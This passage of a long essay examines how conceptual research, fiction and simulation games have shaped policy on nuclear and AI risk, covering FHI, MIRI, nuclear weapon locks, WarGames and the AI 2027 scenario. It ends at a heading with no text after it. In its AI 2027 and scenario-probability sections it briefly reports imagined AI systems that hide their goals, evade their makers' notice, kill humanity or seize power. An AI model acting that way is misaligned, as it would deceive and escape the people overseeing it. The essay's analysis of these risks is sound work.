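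Anthropic's warnings about AI have even been used against it in court. Foretek (2026) reports in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that a group allied with Trump cited the company's own statements about the dangers of frontier models when it urged the court to refuse a rehearing.

The dispute is the best evidence that Anthropic will keep some promises under heavy pressure. It gave up defence business and risked losing customers who also work for the Pentagon. But its two bans concern how others use Claude, so keeping them didn't require it to fall behind its competitors, as a long pause would. The company also survived the dispute. The ruling doesn't bar its products from the rest of the federal government, and investors bought its shares in a record-breaking flotation less than two months later.

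Anthropic had much less influence over what the military did. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic and said it had secured similar limits. The department began removing Claude from its systems. If the full court sides with Anthropic, contractors could use Claude again, but the department could still buy from a competitor.

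## Conceptual research: finding risks, correcting aims and designing measures

AI companies now say that none of them can leave the AI race on its own. Researchers were studying that race before Anthropic existed. In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published *Racing to the Precipice*, a model of competing AI projects in which developers may choose speed over caution when the winner takes everything. They did this work without authority over any company or money to offer one.

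Conceptual researchers hope to lower risk in four main ways. They may identify a danger that nobody is working on, show that a popular action does harm, design a measure that someone in authority can adopt, or found a field so that trained people are available when a decision has to be made.

### Naming a danger

People can budget for a danger only after they have heard of it. In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risks at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Oxford research group he had founded four years earlier. According to Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI hired its first technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Many people who built AI then doubted that AI safety was real science, so FHI staff published at AI conferences.

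Events have supported part of the warning. FHI was unusual in thinking that AI might transform the world fairly soon, and AI has since progressed much faster than most experts expected. But Bostrom also argued that a highly capable system could destroy humanity, and fast progress doesn't confirm that.

Research can also expose false reassurance. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg examined claims that particle accelerators almost certainly won't create something that destroys the planet. As an invented example, suppose physicists calculate a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that they have made a serious mistake, in which case the chance of disaster is one in ten thousand. The possible mistake then contributes 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in ten million, which is a hundred times the risk they calculated. A tiny estimate is therefore no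 more reliable than the reasoning behind it, though this doesn't show that accelerators are dangerous.

### Finding out that a favoured action does harm

Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, defines a "crucial consideration" as an idea or argument that would overturn our conclusions about where to direct our efforts, rather than merely adjust them. He compares discovering one to a hiker's finding, after working out how much water to carry and fine-tuning his route, that the magnet in his compass has come loose and he may be walking in the wrong direction.

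His main example is whether to fund nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and machines at the scale of atoms. Funding it seems right because it could bring better medicine and cleaner energy, but terrorists could use it to make new weapons. If somebody will develop it anyway, it is better for responsible people to do so first, which is a reason to fund them. But if they are already ahead, more money only leaves less time to prepare for the dangers. Perhaps nobody will prepare seriously until a huge project is under way, though, and a project that starts early will take longer to finish, so it should start immediately.

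Bostrom then asks which technology should come first. A superintelligent AI might protect people from nanotechnology, but nanotechnology wouldn't protect them from such an AI, so it would be better for AI to arrive first. That is a reason to oppose funding for nanotechnology. But a small group of opponents will hardly change a national budget, and they will antagonise scientists whom they might have persuaded to add safeguards, so it would be better to befriend the scientists.

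The advice has changed six times, and Bostrom sees no reason to think the argument is complete. Someone who stopped at "responsible people had better get there first" would be left with the usual argument for founding a safety-minded AI company.

The example supports research, because more money or power would only have helped people follow the wrong advice faster. But it is also a reason to distrust research, since the next argument may reverse the current answer too. One response is to prefer actions that look sensible at several stages of the argument, such as staying on good terms with the scientists.

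The organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) went through such a reversal. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 to speed up the development of AI. He then came to believe that an AI much more capable than people could be a threat, and by 2005 the institute was working on managing the danger. A donor who had doubled its budget in the first year would have funded work that its founder soon considered reckless.

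FHI researchers found a similar trap for groups, which they called the "unilateralist's curse". Suppose ten laboratories each discover how to make a virus deadlier, and publishing the method would do more harm than good. Each laboratory has a 90% chance of recognising this. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one well-meaning laboratory publishes is about 65%. The danger grows with the number of people who can act alone. The remedy is for each laboratory to defer to the group's judgement or, preferably, for the group to set up a body that decides for all of them.

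Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson conclude that people worried about existential risk should prioritise strategy research, which studies how best to reach a broad goal, over other research while they remain so unsure what helps. They criticise the habit of trying to persuade influential people of whatever seems important, because a clumsy approach to the wrong officials could make governments less willing to listen later. They say research is less likely to do direct harm because its advice is general and there is time to correct it before anyone acts.

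Rozendal and colleagues also expect the returns to change as a field matures. Progress is slow at first because the questions are hard to separate, speeds up as each answer raises new questions, and slows again once researchers have answered the big questions or given up on them. At that point, more specific research does more good. Rozendal and colleagues had an interest in the conclusion, since their article was partly a justification for founding Convergence, a strategy research organisation. They concede that it is hard to learn some things, such as how receptive officials are, without talking to officials.

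### Fred Iklé and the locks on nuclear weapons

Officials can do more with a warning if it comes with a remedy. *Advanced AI Governance*, a 2023 literature review, separates research that clarifies problems from research that identifies options for dealing with them. Fred Iklé did both in one memorandum about nuclear weapons.

Iklé was a social scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked mainly for the US Air Force. RAND led much of the early American thinking about nuclear strategy, according to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023). The danger he studied was growing. Crews had kept the nuclear core of earlier bombs separate from the explosives until shortly before use, so a crash couldn't cause a nuclear explosion. The newer "sealed-pit" weapons always had the core inside the explosives, and the military was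 putting many of them on high alert.

In *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation*, Iklé (1958) proposed putting locks on nuclear weapons so that anyone who got hold of one couldn't set it off without permission. He also proposed wider use of sensors that keep a weapon from firing until they detect the conditions of real use. In a missile, for example, a sensor can leave part of the arming circuit open until launch, so a technician's mistake on the ground can't arm the warhead.

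The United States adopted both ideas within five years. It fitted sensors to existing weapons in 1959–61, according to *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001). Stevens was a safety engineer at Sandia, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. In October 1961 Sandia recommended coded controls and a rule that nobody should have access to a weapon alone, according to the National Security Archive (2022).

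In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, later known as permissive action links, for all American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands. According to an OpEdNews account, his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had given him a list of options, and Kennedy chose one that covered American as well as allied forces. The locks were meant to stop both a deranged individual and a commander who might fire too soon in a crisis. By March 1963 the work had top priority, according to The President and the Bomb's *Document Library*.

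Iklé deserves only part of the credit. The Federation of American Scientists' *Acceptable Nuclear Risks* notes that the US Army had studied the risk of accidental detonation in 1955 and Sandia in 1957. Stevens writes that sensing devices arrived in 1958, the year of Iklé's memorandum, and the National Security Archive credits Sandia's engineers with the concept. The political push for coded locks came after members of Congress toured NATO bases in 1960 and saw how lightly American soldiers guarded the weapons. Without Iklé, the United States would probably still have got the locks, though perhaps later.

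The military resisted. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no device could make weapons both safer and readier for use, and they cared more about readiness. Sandia's staff also annoyed the air force by calling the sensors "goofproofers", and officers replied that they had no goof-offs. The coded locks were first called "Prescribed Action Links", but their supporters replaced "Prescribed" with "Permissive", which they thought was less likely to offend.

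Even after the locks became policy, officers could defeat them. In a passage quoted in *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence*, the former missile officer Bruce Blair says that Strategic Air Command set the locks on its Minuteman missiles to all zeros, so that everyone knew the combination. Blair told Robert McNamara, who had been defence secretary at the time and had insisted on the locks. McNamara was outraged. (The air force has denied that it ever used such a code to enable the missiles.)

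Nobody knows how much the locks and sensors reduced the risk of nuclear war, but the danger of an accidental explosion was real. When a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961, one of its four-megaton bombs went through most of its arming sequence as it fell. According to Sandia's reports, a single switch in the "safe" position kept it from exploding. An accidental explosion could have started a war if either side had mistaken it for an attack.

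### The Franck Report

In June 1945 a committee of seven scientists at the atomic bomb project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, finished a report on how the bomb would affect world politics. They warned that the United States couldn't keep the bomb to itself, because scientists elsewhere knew the basic physics, and guessed that other countries might need only three or four years to overcome the American lead. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for an international agreement. They recommended first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before observers from many countries.

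Their forecast was good. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and the arms race followed. But the report didn't change the decision to use the bomb. On 1 June 1945 the committee advising the war secretary, Henry Stimson, had already recommended using it on Japan without warning. Franck took his report to Washington but didn't get to see Stimson. Four scientific advisers, including Robert Oppenheimer, then reported that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war.

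Only weeks before the bomb was ready, Franck's committee asked the government to give up a use of it that might end the war. Secrecy also kept the scientists from appealing to the public. Iklé asked for an addition to weapons that the military could keep. He worked for an organisation that the air force already paid for advice, and his idea could be adopted later, under a sympathetic president. Access, timing and how much the government had to give up therefore explain the difference in results better than the quality of the reasoning does.

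It isn't clear that adopting Franck's advice would have prevented the arms race, since Stalin already had spies inside the American project and scientists working on a Soviet bomb. But the report had a later effect through the people who wrote it. Eugene Rabinowitch, one of its main authors, co-founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that December, and others joined the successful campaign for civilian control of atomic energy in the United States.

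### Research as a product and research as a way to train people

*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2020) gives a reason to count Rabinowitch's later career as part of the value of the research. Allan Dafoe, who led FHI's programme on how governments and companies should manage AI, says that research produces "assets" that later help somebody, perhaps a chief executive, general or head of state, make a good decision. An asset might be a technical solution, a shared sense of danger, or an adviser whom the decision-maker trusts.

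Under what Dafoe calls the product model, funders pay mainly for written answers to particular questions. That suits vaccine research, where everyone knows what the product should do. Under the field-building model, most of the value comes from doing the research. Researchers become more competent, meet experts from other disciplines and gain authority. Junior researchers get training, and employers learn which of them are good.

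Dafoe estimates that perhaps 80% of the value of research on AI governance comes from assets other than the written product. If so, a funder who counts only the written product misses about four-fifths of the value. In the earlier invented example comparing strategies, a paper mainly raises *i*, the chance that anyone knows a workable measure. A researcher who becomes a minister's adviser may also raise *a*, the chance that someone adopts it.

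Dafoe gives the example of the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control in 1945–46. Even with perfect technical knowledge, nobody could have written a suitable plan years earlier, because so much depended on quarrels over Eastern Europe, espionage and the negotiators' personalities. The most serious American plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, needed the technical brilliance of people like Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, nearly blocked it, and Bernard Baruch, who presented the American proposal to the United Nations, distorted it and argued for it badly. Dafoe expects any detailed plan for controlling AI written many years in advance to fail too. He wants experts who can adapt what they know when the time comes and who have the trust of the people making the decisions.

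The 80% figure is a guess by someone whose programme benefited from it. It also makes research hard to fault, since a researcher can always defend a useless paper as good training. Dafoe thinks funders should still emphasise good written work, because people learn by producing it and others can judge them by it. A better test of field-building is what the trained people go on to do. Carrick Flynn, for example, was on FHI's governance staff in 2017. His training gave him expertise on pandemics and AI, but he later lost the Oregon congressional race described above.

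### The Future of Humanity Institute

FHI is the best-known attempt to do conceptual research on existential risk, and Sandberg's final report is the fullest account of the institute. He worked there from 2006 until it closed in 2024, and he describes the report as an epitaph that is neither complete nor unbiased.

The institute began as a three-year project with Bostrom and three salaried researchers, and grew to about 40 staff at its peak, just before the Covid pandemic. The grants Sandberg lists total a little over £20 million over 19 years. The two networks of AI super PACs spent about four times that total on the 2026 midterms. The institute's largest grant, £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy in 2018, went partly unspent because the university restricted hiring.

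FHI was prolific from the start, producing 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books between November 2005 and July 2007. Sandberg admits that some of this work served mainly to satisfy funders. Its more important publications came later, especially *Superintelligence* and Ord's *The Precipice*, and early research on AI governance and on harmful information in biotechnology. Sandberg also says that a paper on measures against Covid became one of the ten most widely referenced in the history of the journal *Science*, which is hard to believe if he means academic citations.

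Sandberg's claims about policy mostly concern access. At least eight people from FHI spoke to the British parliament. FHI co-wrote *Future Proof*, a 2021 report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks, which a government minister mentioned favourably in a speech. Several junior researchers worked temporarily in government. Sandberg says that Bostrom was invited to address the UN General Assembly, but Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes the 2015 event as a briefing to a UN committee. None of these examples shows that FHI changed officials' decisions.

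Ord's work with the United Nations comes closer. According to Sandberg, Ord helped with the 2020 edition of the UN's *Human Development Report* and gave the secretary-general's staff advice about future generations and existential risk. In 2021 Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, quoted *The Precipice* in a speech to the General Assembly, and the secretary-general proposed a special envoy for future generations. In 2024 the member states adopted a declaration on future generations. The timing is consistent with Ord having had some influence, but the declaration isn't binding, many other people had campaigned for it, and Sandberg doesn't say which of Ord's suggestions the UN took up.

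FHI has a stronger claim to have founded a field. Its AI governance programme became its largest team and left Oxford in 2021 as the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became the first executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Sandberg acknowledges that other people did much of the work to build these fields. He thinks FHI did well because it took a long view, worked on important subjects before they became fashionable, and hired from many disciplines. He concludes that long-term grants with few conditions are worth more than big ones.

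He also admits that FHI's leaders put too little effort into relations with the university, misjudged how their messages would sound to outsiders, and kept an informal structure after the institute had outgrown it. The philosophy faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and later declined to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Getting one small grant paid into FHI's account, after everyone had approved it, took 308 emails, and staff jokingly called the work of reading and writing that many emails one "Oxford".

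Ough gives more of the other side, though FHI's main funder also funds his magazine. He quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote on the EA Forum that FHI constantly suffered serious consequences for being uncooperative. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's programme for young scholars, resigned in 2021. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's intellect but said Bostrom delegated badly and put his own research ahead of relations with the university.

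The quarrel had practical consequences. Jan Kulveit had led a Covid forecasting project during the first wave and wanted to expand it to warn the world about a second. A donor offered the money, but the university's procedures made it too hard to accept, so he dropped the expansion. Although FHI had ideas, willing staff and funding, it still needed permission from people it had neglected.

### Working without feedback

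Someone who studies human extinction never gets a result as clear as a collapsed bridge, which shows an engineer that the design was flawed. Bostrom points out that billions of people have tried to live good ordinary lives and have learned from what went wrong, while hardly anyone has tried to improve the next billion years. Researchers may therefore mistake clever arguments for sound ones, and colleagues who share their assumptions may not correct them.

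Some of their claims can be tested on a smaller scale. FHI's biosafety team noticed the coronavirus early in 2020 and told colleagues to prepare to work from home, which proved good advice. Franck's committee could compare its forecast with the date of the first Soviet test. FHI also helped pioneer surveys of when AI experts expect human-level AI. Experts in later surveys have tended to give earlier dates, which shows that their previous answers weren't very reliable.

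The attention research receives is a worse guide. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, working on an Oxford programme linked to FHI, estimated that automation put 47% of American jobs at risk. Sandberg calls the claim widely cited and misunderstood. The estimate covered jobs that machines might become able to do, but many readers took it as a forecast of unemployment.

Researchers, politicians and donors can't observe whether they have prevented extinction, but politicians and donors do find out whether a bill passed or a laboratory was built. A researcher may work on an argument for ten years without getting comparable feedback. This is a good reason for researchers to make forecasts that others can check, and for funders to support an argument's critics as well as its proponents.

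### When ideas backfire

Some true information does harm when it spreads, which researchers call an information hazard. Naming a danger can draw the wrong people's attention to it. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, then an al-Qaeda leader, wrote in a memo that his group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. The Westerners who said so presumably wanted better defences. Researchers can reduce this risk by discussing defences without describing methods, or by briefing officials privately, but privacy makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes.

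*Superintelligence* may have backfired on a larger scale by inspiring the companies it warned about. Elon Musk publicly praised the book and later gave money to FHI, and Sam Altman called it "the best thing I've seen" on AI risk, according to Ough. They founded OpenAI with others about a year and a half after it was published. Bostrom's argument that the first superintelligent system might decide humanity's future gave ambitious people a reason to want a say in who built it.

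*Superintelligence* probably helped persuade OpenAI's founders to act, but nobody can say whether they would otherwise have done nothing or founded a similar company a year later. Altman and Musk were also worried about Google, and recent progress had already convinced investors that AI would be valuable. DeepMind was founded before the book was published, but the wider group of people who discussed AI risk may have helped it too. Demis Hassabis spoke at FHI's conference in January 2011, and DeepMind's founders reportedly met an early investor, Peter Thiel, through a summit that MIRI organised.

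By Rethink Priorities' threshold, FHI's roughly £20 million (about $30 million) was well spent if it lowered existential risk by at least 0.045 basis points. If a year of safety research lowers that risk by one percentage point, as McAleese guesses, bringing highly capable AI forward by about four hours would cancel the benefit. But by the same guess, any safety research that FHI brought forward would have lowered the risk. Both effects could easily be much larger than the threshold, and it isn't known which is larger.

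Safety research can also make AI more useful and so speed up its development. Jan Leike, who had worked at FHI, later helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people compare a system's answers and the developer trains the system to give the kind people prefer. It was meant as a step towards systems that do what people want. Ough says it now underlies every major language model. It also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell, which brought more money into the race to build AI.

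Paul Christiano, another of its inventors, has argued that the method sped up AI only modestly and that researchers needed it before they could study harder problems. The first point is plausible because companies had strong commercial reasons to find some way to make their models follow instructions. But this is less reassuring about future work, since the most useful safety methods will often be the ones companies most want to sell.

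Purely conceptual work carries less of this risk because it rarely gives engineers anything to build. But its effects on what people want to do can be as large as those of any technical discovery, and harder to foresee.

### Why MIRI turned to policy

After changing its aim in the early 2000s, MIRI worked mostly on theory. Its researchers tried to work out, largely with mathematics and philosophy, how to design a very capable AI that would pursue the right goals and let people correct it. Its funding for this work included a $7.7 million grant from Open Philanthropy in 2020. But at the end of that year, MIRI said that the research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed and that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to continue.

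In January 2024 MIRI announced that its priorities were now policy and public communication. Its leaders had concluded that AI was advancing much faster than anyone was learning to control it, and that continuing would probably lead to human extinction. They thought technical research was very unlikely to succeed in time without a long delay, which only governments could impose. The public reaction to ChatGPT had also made them more hopeful that people would listen. MIRI now wants an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans until people understand such systems far better. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the case to a wide audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

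MIRI's experience is evidence that good researchers with enough money can work for years on a hard problem without solving it. It is weaker evidence that others should give up research. MIRI's approach may have been unusually difficult, and many researchers at AI companies and universities think experiments on real systems are making progress. MIRI's conclusion also depends on how much time is left. Ord's argument about timing implies that broad research loses value when a decision is close, because its results may come too late to inform it.

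MIRI still faces conceptual problems after the change. A treaty to halt AI would have to define which systems it prohibits, and inspectors would need a way to tell a forbidden training run from an ordinary one. MIRI's governance researchers now work on questions like these, and the organization still does some technical research.

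## Scenarios, fiction and simulation games

Researchers can define a forbidden training run precisely without knowing what a president would do on discovering one in an allied country a week before an election. They can use scenarios, fiction and simulation games to try to answer such questions in advance. These methods may help people discover dangers, because a novelist who has to get the characters from peace to war may find a route that appears in no data set. They may also help persuade someone with authority by making an abstract danger vivid.

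Evidence that stories or games persuade people isn't evidence that they produce new insights, or vice versa. A film can alarm a president even if his experts learn nothing new from it, and players can learn something from a game that no minister hears about.

### How novelists started a nuclear war

The economist Thomas Schelling thought that analysts had left accidental war to novelists, so in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960) he looked at how war starts in three novels. In Nevil Shute's *On the Beach*, Albania bombs Naples and the war spreads from there, which Schelling found a little too easy. In Pat Frank's *Alas, Babylon*, a stray rocket hits the Syrian port of Latakia during a crisis. Schelling most admired Peter Bryant's *Red Alert*, about an American general who believes that war is inevitable and tries to force his country to strike first. He considered it more thoughtful than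 any non-fiction on how a war might begin. He assumed that Bryant had invented crucial details of how the air force worked, but he was impressed that anyone could invent such a plausible story. He also admired its climax, in which the two governments bargain at the last minute.

Schelling's main point is that wars are caused by decisions, not accidents. Suppose a radar operator mistakes a meteor for a missile. A president who thinks an attack could destroy all his missiles within fifteen minutes is under terrible pressure to launch them. If the missiles are safe in submarines, he can wait for better evidence. His opponent knows this, so he has less reason to fear a hasty attack and can wait too.

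A precaution may therefore cause more accidents and still make war less likely. Schelling's example is keeping some bombers in the air at all times, where a surprise attack can't destroy them. American bombers on such patrols crashed with hydrogen bombs aboard, in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, and no war followed. By the same reasoning, disarmament could be dangerous if it left a country with so few weapons that it had to use them quickly or lose them.

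It isn't clear how much of this Schelling learned from novels. He had already written about the mutual fear of surprise attack at RAND in 1958, so the novels may only have given him illustrations. *Red Alert* is more likely to have drawn his attention to the brink of war. If both sides go on full alert and then want to stand down, whichever relaxes first is exposed to attack. Schelling recommended working out a schedule for standing down beforehand and having facilities ready for quick negotiation.

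The film director Stanley Kubrick read Schelling's review when a London newspaper reprinted it. According to Marginal Revolution's *Schelling and Kubrick* (2005), he hired the novelist, whose real name was Peter George, to write a screenplay. Kubrick and George then spent an afternoon and evening with Schelling and two other nuclear theorists, trying to update the plot for an age of intercontinental missiles. They had great trouble starting the fictional war and decided that it would take "somebody crazy in the Air Force". The film became *Dr. Strangelove*. Their difficulty suggested that the other routes to war they tried were harder than people feared. Fred Iklé had recommended locks on nuclear weapons in 1958, partly to stop such a person.

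### The Washington–Moscow hotline

Schelling sometimes gets credit for the hotline between Washington and Moscow. His article says each government should be able to tell the other quickly that an accident has happened, but it doesn't propose a direct line. Jess Gorkin, editor of the American magazine *Parade*, had publicly called for one in March 1960, six months before Schelling's article first appeared.

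The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 did much more than the earlier writers to bring about the hotline. Some messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive while their forces were on alert. Miller (2020) traces the hotline agreement in *Nuclear Hotlines* to an American working paper of that December on reducing the risk of war through accident, miscalculation or failure of communications. The paper noted how easily one side can misconstrue what the other is doing. The two governments signed the agreement in June 1963. Schelling advised the Kennedy administration, so his ideas may have reached the people who drafted the paper, but the crisis had already made the problem obvious. At most, the earlier writers probably helped officials settle on a remedy sooner.

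### *WarGames* and computer security

In the film *WarGames* (1983), a teenager breaks into a military computer, mistakes it for a game and nearly starts a nuclear war. President Reagan watched it at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after its release. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan (2016), Reagan described the plot at a White House meeting a few days later and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. Vessey came back a week later and said "the problem is much worse than you think." After fifteen months of memos and studies, Reagan signed a secret directive on computer security. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls the film one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy.

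Reagan's *Diary Entry* (1983) for 8 June, the day of the meeting, covers arms talks and a visit by a basketball team but doesn't mention the film. The directive itself, the White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 145* (1984), doesn't mention the film either. It orders agencies to protect computers and communications that handle sensitive information, and gives the National Security Agency (NSA) a central role. It also continues programmes begun under an earlier directive, so the government already had a policy that the film could have sped up or broadened. These omissions don't refute Kaplan, since a presidential directive would be unlikely to cite a teen movie.

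*WarGames* made people in authority more likely to adopt a remedy for poor computer security, though it offered no better remedy and showed experts nothing new. One of its advisers, the RAND computer scientist Willis Ware, had spent years warning the Pentagon about intruders. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, the screenwriter Lawrence Lasker recalls Ware telling him that staff left supposedly sealed systems open so that they could work from home at weekends. Luck and connections also helped, since Lasker had known the Reagans since childhood and arranged the screening through Nancy Reagan's office.

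The technology lawyer Kevin Bankston told MEL Magazine that congressional committees watched clips from *WarGames* while considering the first federal laws against hacking. Congress later took away much of the power the directive had given the NSA, because members feared for Americans' privacy.

It is hard to say how much *WarGames* affected Reagan himself. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was at the screening and watched hundreds of films with him, wrote in The Washington Times (2018) that it was the only one he knew of that had affected Reagan's thinking as president. But he told MEL Magazine that Reagan watched films for entertainment and had formed his views on nuclear weapons long before. The two statements are compatible if the film did not change Reagan's opinions but prompted him to ask a question, which his staff would then have to look into.

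The resulting directive had little to do with the film's main warning. General James Hartinger, who ran the air defence command shown in *WarGames*, liked the script for its message that people should stay in control of nuclear weapons. The directive covers break-ins and intercepted messages, but not who decides to launch. It may have made accidental war a little less likely by protecting military computers, but that is hard to establish.

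The social scientist David Kirby uses the term "WarGames effect" for scientists' attempts to frighten the public and politicians into action by advising film-makers. Advisers on two asteroid films of 1998, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, hoped to make people take the danger seriously, and Kirby says that public hearings followed. Another scientist worked on *Contagion* (2011) to alert people to the danger of pandemics, but the United States was badly prepared for Covid nine years later.

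### *The Day After*

The influence of *The Day After*, a television film that shows a Soviet attack destroying Lawrence, Kansas, is harder to judge. Reagan saw it on 10 October 1983, six weeks before the public did. He wrote that day that it "left me greatly depressed" and concluded that the United States must do everything it could to have a deterrent and prevent a nuclear war. On 18 November he dismissed the film as "anti-nuke" propaganda and planned to present it as a reason to continue his existing policies. His secretary of state, George Shultz, would appear on the same channel right after the broadcast, which drew about 100 million viewers.

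The diary is good evidence that the film upset Reagan, but not that it changed his mind. The entry for 18 November records other influences. That day he had a military briefing on the plan for responding to a nuclear attack, which he called "a most sobering experience". He had also come to think that Soviet leaders were genuinely afraid of being attacked, and he discussed new channels to Moscow with Shultz.

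Reagan's hostility to nuclear weapons predated *The Day After*. In March 1983 he had called for a defence that would make them obsolete, and War on the Rocks reports that declassified records confirm his deep loathing of them. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, gives more credit to critics of the arms race, including nuclear freeze campaigners. The film's director, Nicholas Meyer, has said it is a myth that Reagan sent him a telegram crediting the film with a part in the later summit with Gorbachev.

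The effect on the public may have been small as well. William Adams and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the broadcast and found little change in their opinions. Perhaps most viewers already knew that nuclear war would be terrible but disagreed about how to prevent it, which a film about the aftermath couldn't settle.

### *AI 2027*

The best-known recent AI scenario is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI the year before. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose systems take over most of its programming and then its research during 2027. China steals one of its models, and the US government is afraid to slow down. In one ending, AI systems that have been hiding their real goals kill humanity. In the other, people regain control, but a small committee ends up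 with enormous power.

The team wrote the story in stages, first describing what they expected up to the middle of 2025, then what would follow from that, and so on until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and did it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people played the companies and governments involved, and on comments from more than 100 readers. They also published separate forecasts of computing power, the speed of AI research, security and the goals that AI systems might acquire. This process produced the disastrous ending. They added the happier one afterwards to show how things might go better.

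Working in stages forced them to be specific. Writing a scenario with dates requires estimating how much AI would speed up AI research and with which chips, rather than saying only that it might. Researchers already knew about most of the dangers in the story, so its main contribution was to show how those dangers might interact.

Vice-president JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. Asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on. In the scenario, this kind of reasoning helps lead to disaster. Like Reagan after *The Day After*, Vance could take the danger seriously without accepting the remedy many of the story's admirers favour. There is no good evidence that reading *AI 2027* changed any of his decisions.

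In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its scenario's predictions for 2025. It found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, while most of the qualitative predictions were on track. At that rate, a milestone set for 24 months after publication would take about 37 months. In the scenario, AI agents scored 85% on a common programming test by the middle of 2025, but the best actual score was about 75%. This is a respectable result, but the project was grading its own work, and the predictions for 2025 were the easiest because they covered only the first few months after publication, before AI takes over its own development in the scenario.

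The title also caused confusion. 2027 was close to the date Kokotajlo thought most likely, but his median was 2028, and some of his co-authors expected a later date.

### Intelligence Rising

Whoever writes a scenario controls every character. In a game, other people make the decisions and can surprise the designers. Schelling, who ran crisis games for American officials in 1961, used to say that nobody can list the things that would never occur to him. A player on the opposing team can sometimes think of them.

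Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game by Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and colleagues, applies the method to AI. Teams play leading AI companies and governments, such as those of the United States and China. Each round, they choose which technologies to develop from a tree in which some advances unlock others. They also negotiate, adopt policies and take secret actions such as spying. Facilitators decide the outcomes, partly by rolling dice.

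*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games played over four years. Players often raced to develop AI, which made the game world less stable. Good outcomes usually required cooperation between teams with strong reasons to compete. Players made international agreements but had trouble maintaining them. Cybersecurity was critical because a team could wipe out a rival's lead by stealing its work. Unexpected crises often changed the course of a game.

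These are the facilitators' impressions, not results from a controlled experiment. The designers chose the technologies, their dangers and the rewards for developing them first, so it isn't surprising that racing often went badly. The players' behaviour is more informative. If people who know that a race is dangerous still race, warning them about it probably won't be enough. But players in an afternoon game don't risk their jobs or their countries, so they may take risks that a real minister would avoid.

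Some evidence suggests that role-play can reveal how people will act. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, compared ways of predicting decisions in eight real conflicts, including industrial disputes and a hostile takeover. Students who acted out the parties' roles reached the actual decision about 60% of the time, while game theorists who read the same descriptions predicted it about a third of the time. Unlike a race to build AI that outperforms its makers, these conflicts had only a few possible outcomes and involved familiar human motives.

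### Why a detailed story seems likelier than it is

Every detail in a scenario is another thing that has to come true. Suppose a story of AI disaster has five steps: a company automates its research, the new systems acquire harmful goals, their makers fail to notice, the government lets the project continue, and the systems gain enough power that nobody can stop them. If each step has a 70% chance given the ones before, the whole story has a chance of 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Yet a reader who finds each step likely may think the whole story is likely.

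Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that professionals make this mistake too. They asked one group of forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then suspend relations. The second scenario can't be likelier than the first, because it requires both the suspension and an invasion. But the forecasters who read about Poland gave an average estimate more than three times as high. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

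The calculation can also make the danger look too small. The result is very sensitive to the probability assigned to each step. If each step has a 90% chance instead of 70%, the five-step story has a 59% chance. There may also be many routes to the same disaster. If there were ten independent routes, each with a 5% chance, the chance that at least one led to disaster would be about 40%. A critic who shows that *AI 2027* is unlikely to happen as written has therefore shown very little about the danger of AI.

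### Whose purposes the stories serve

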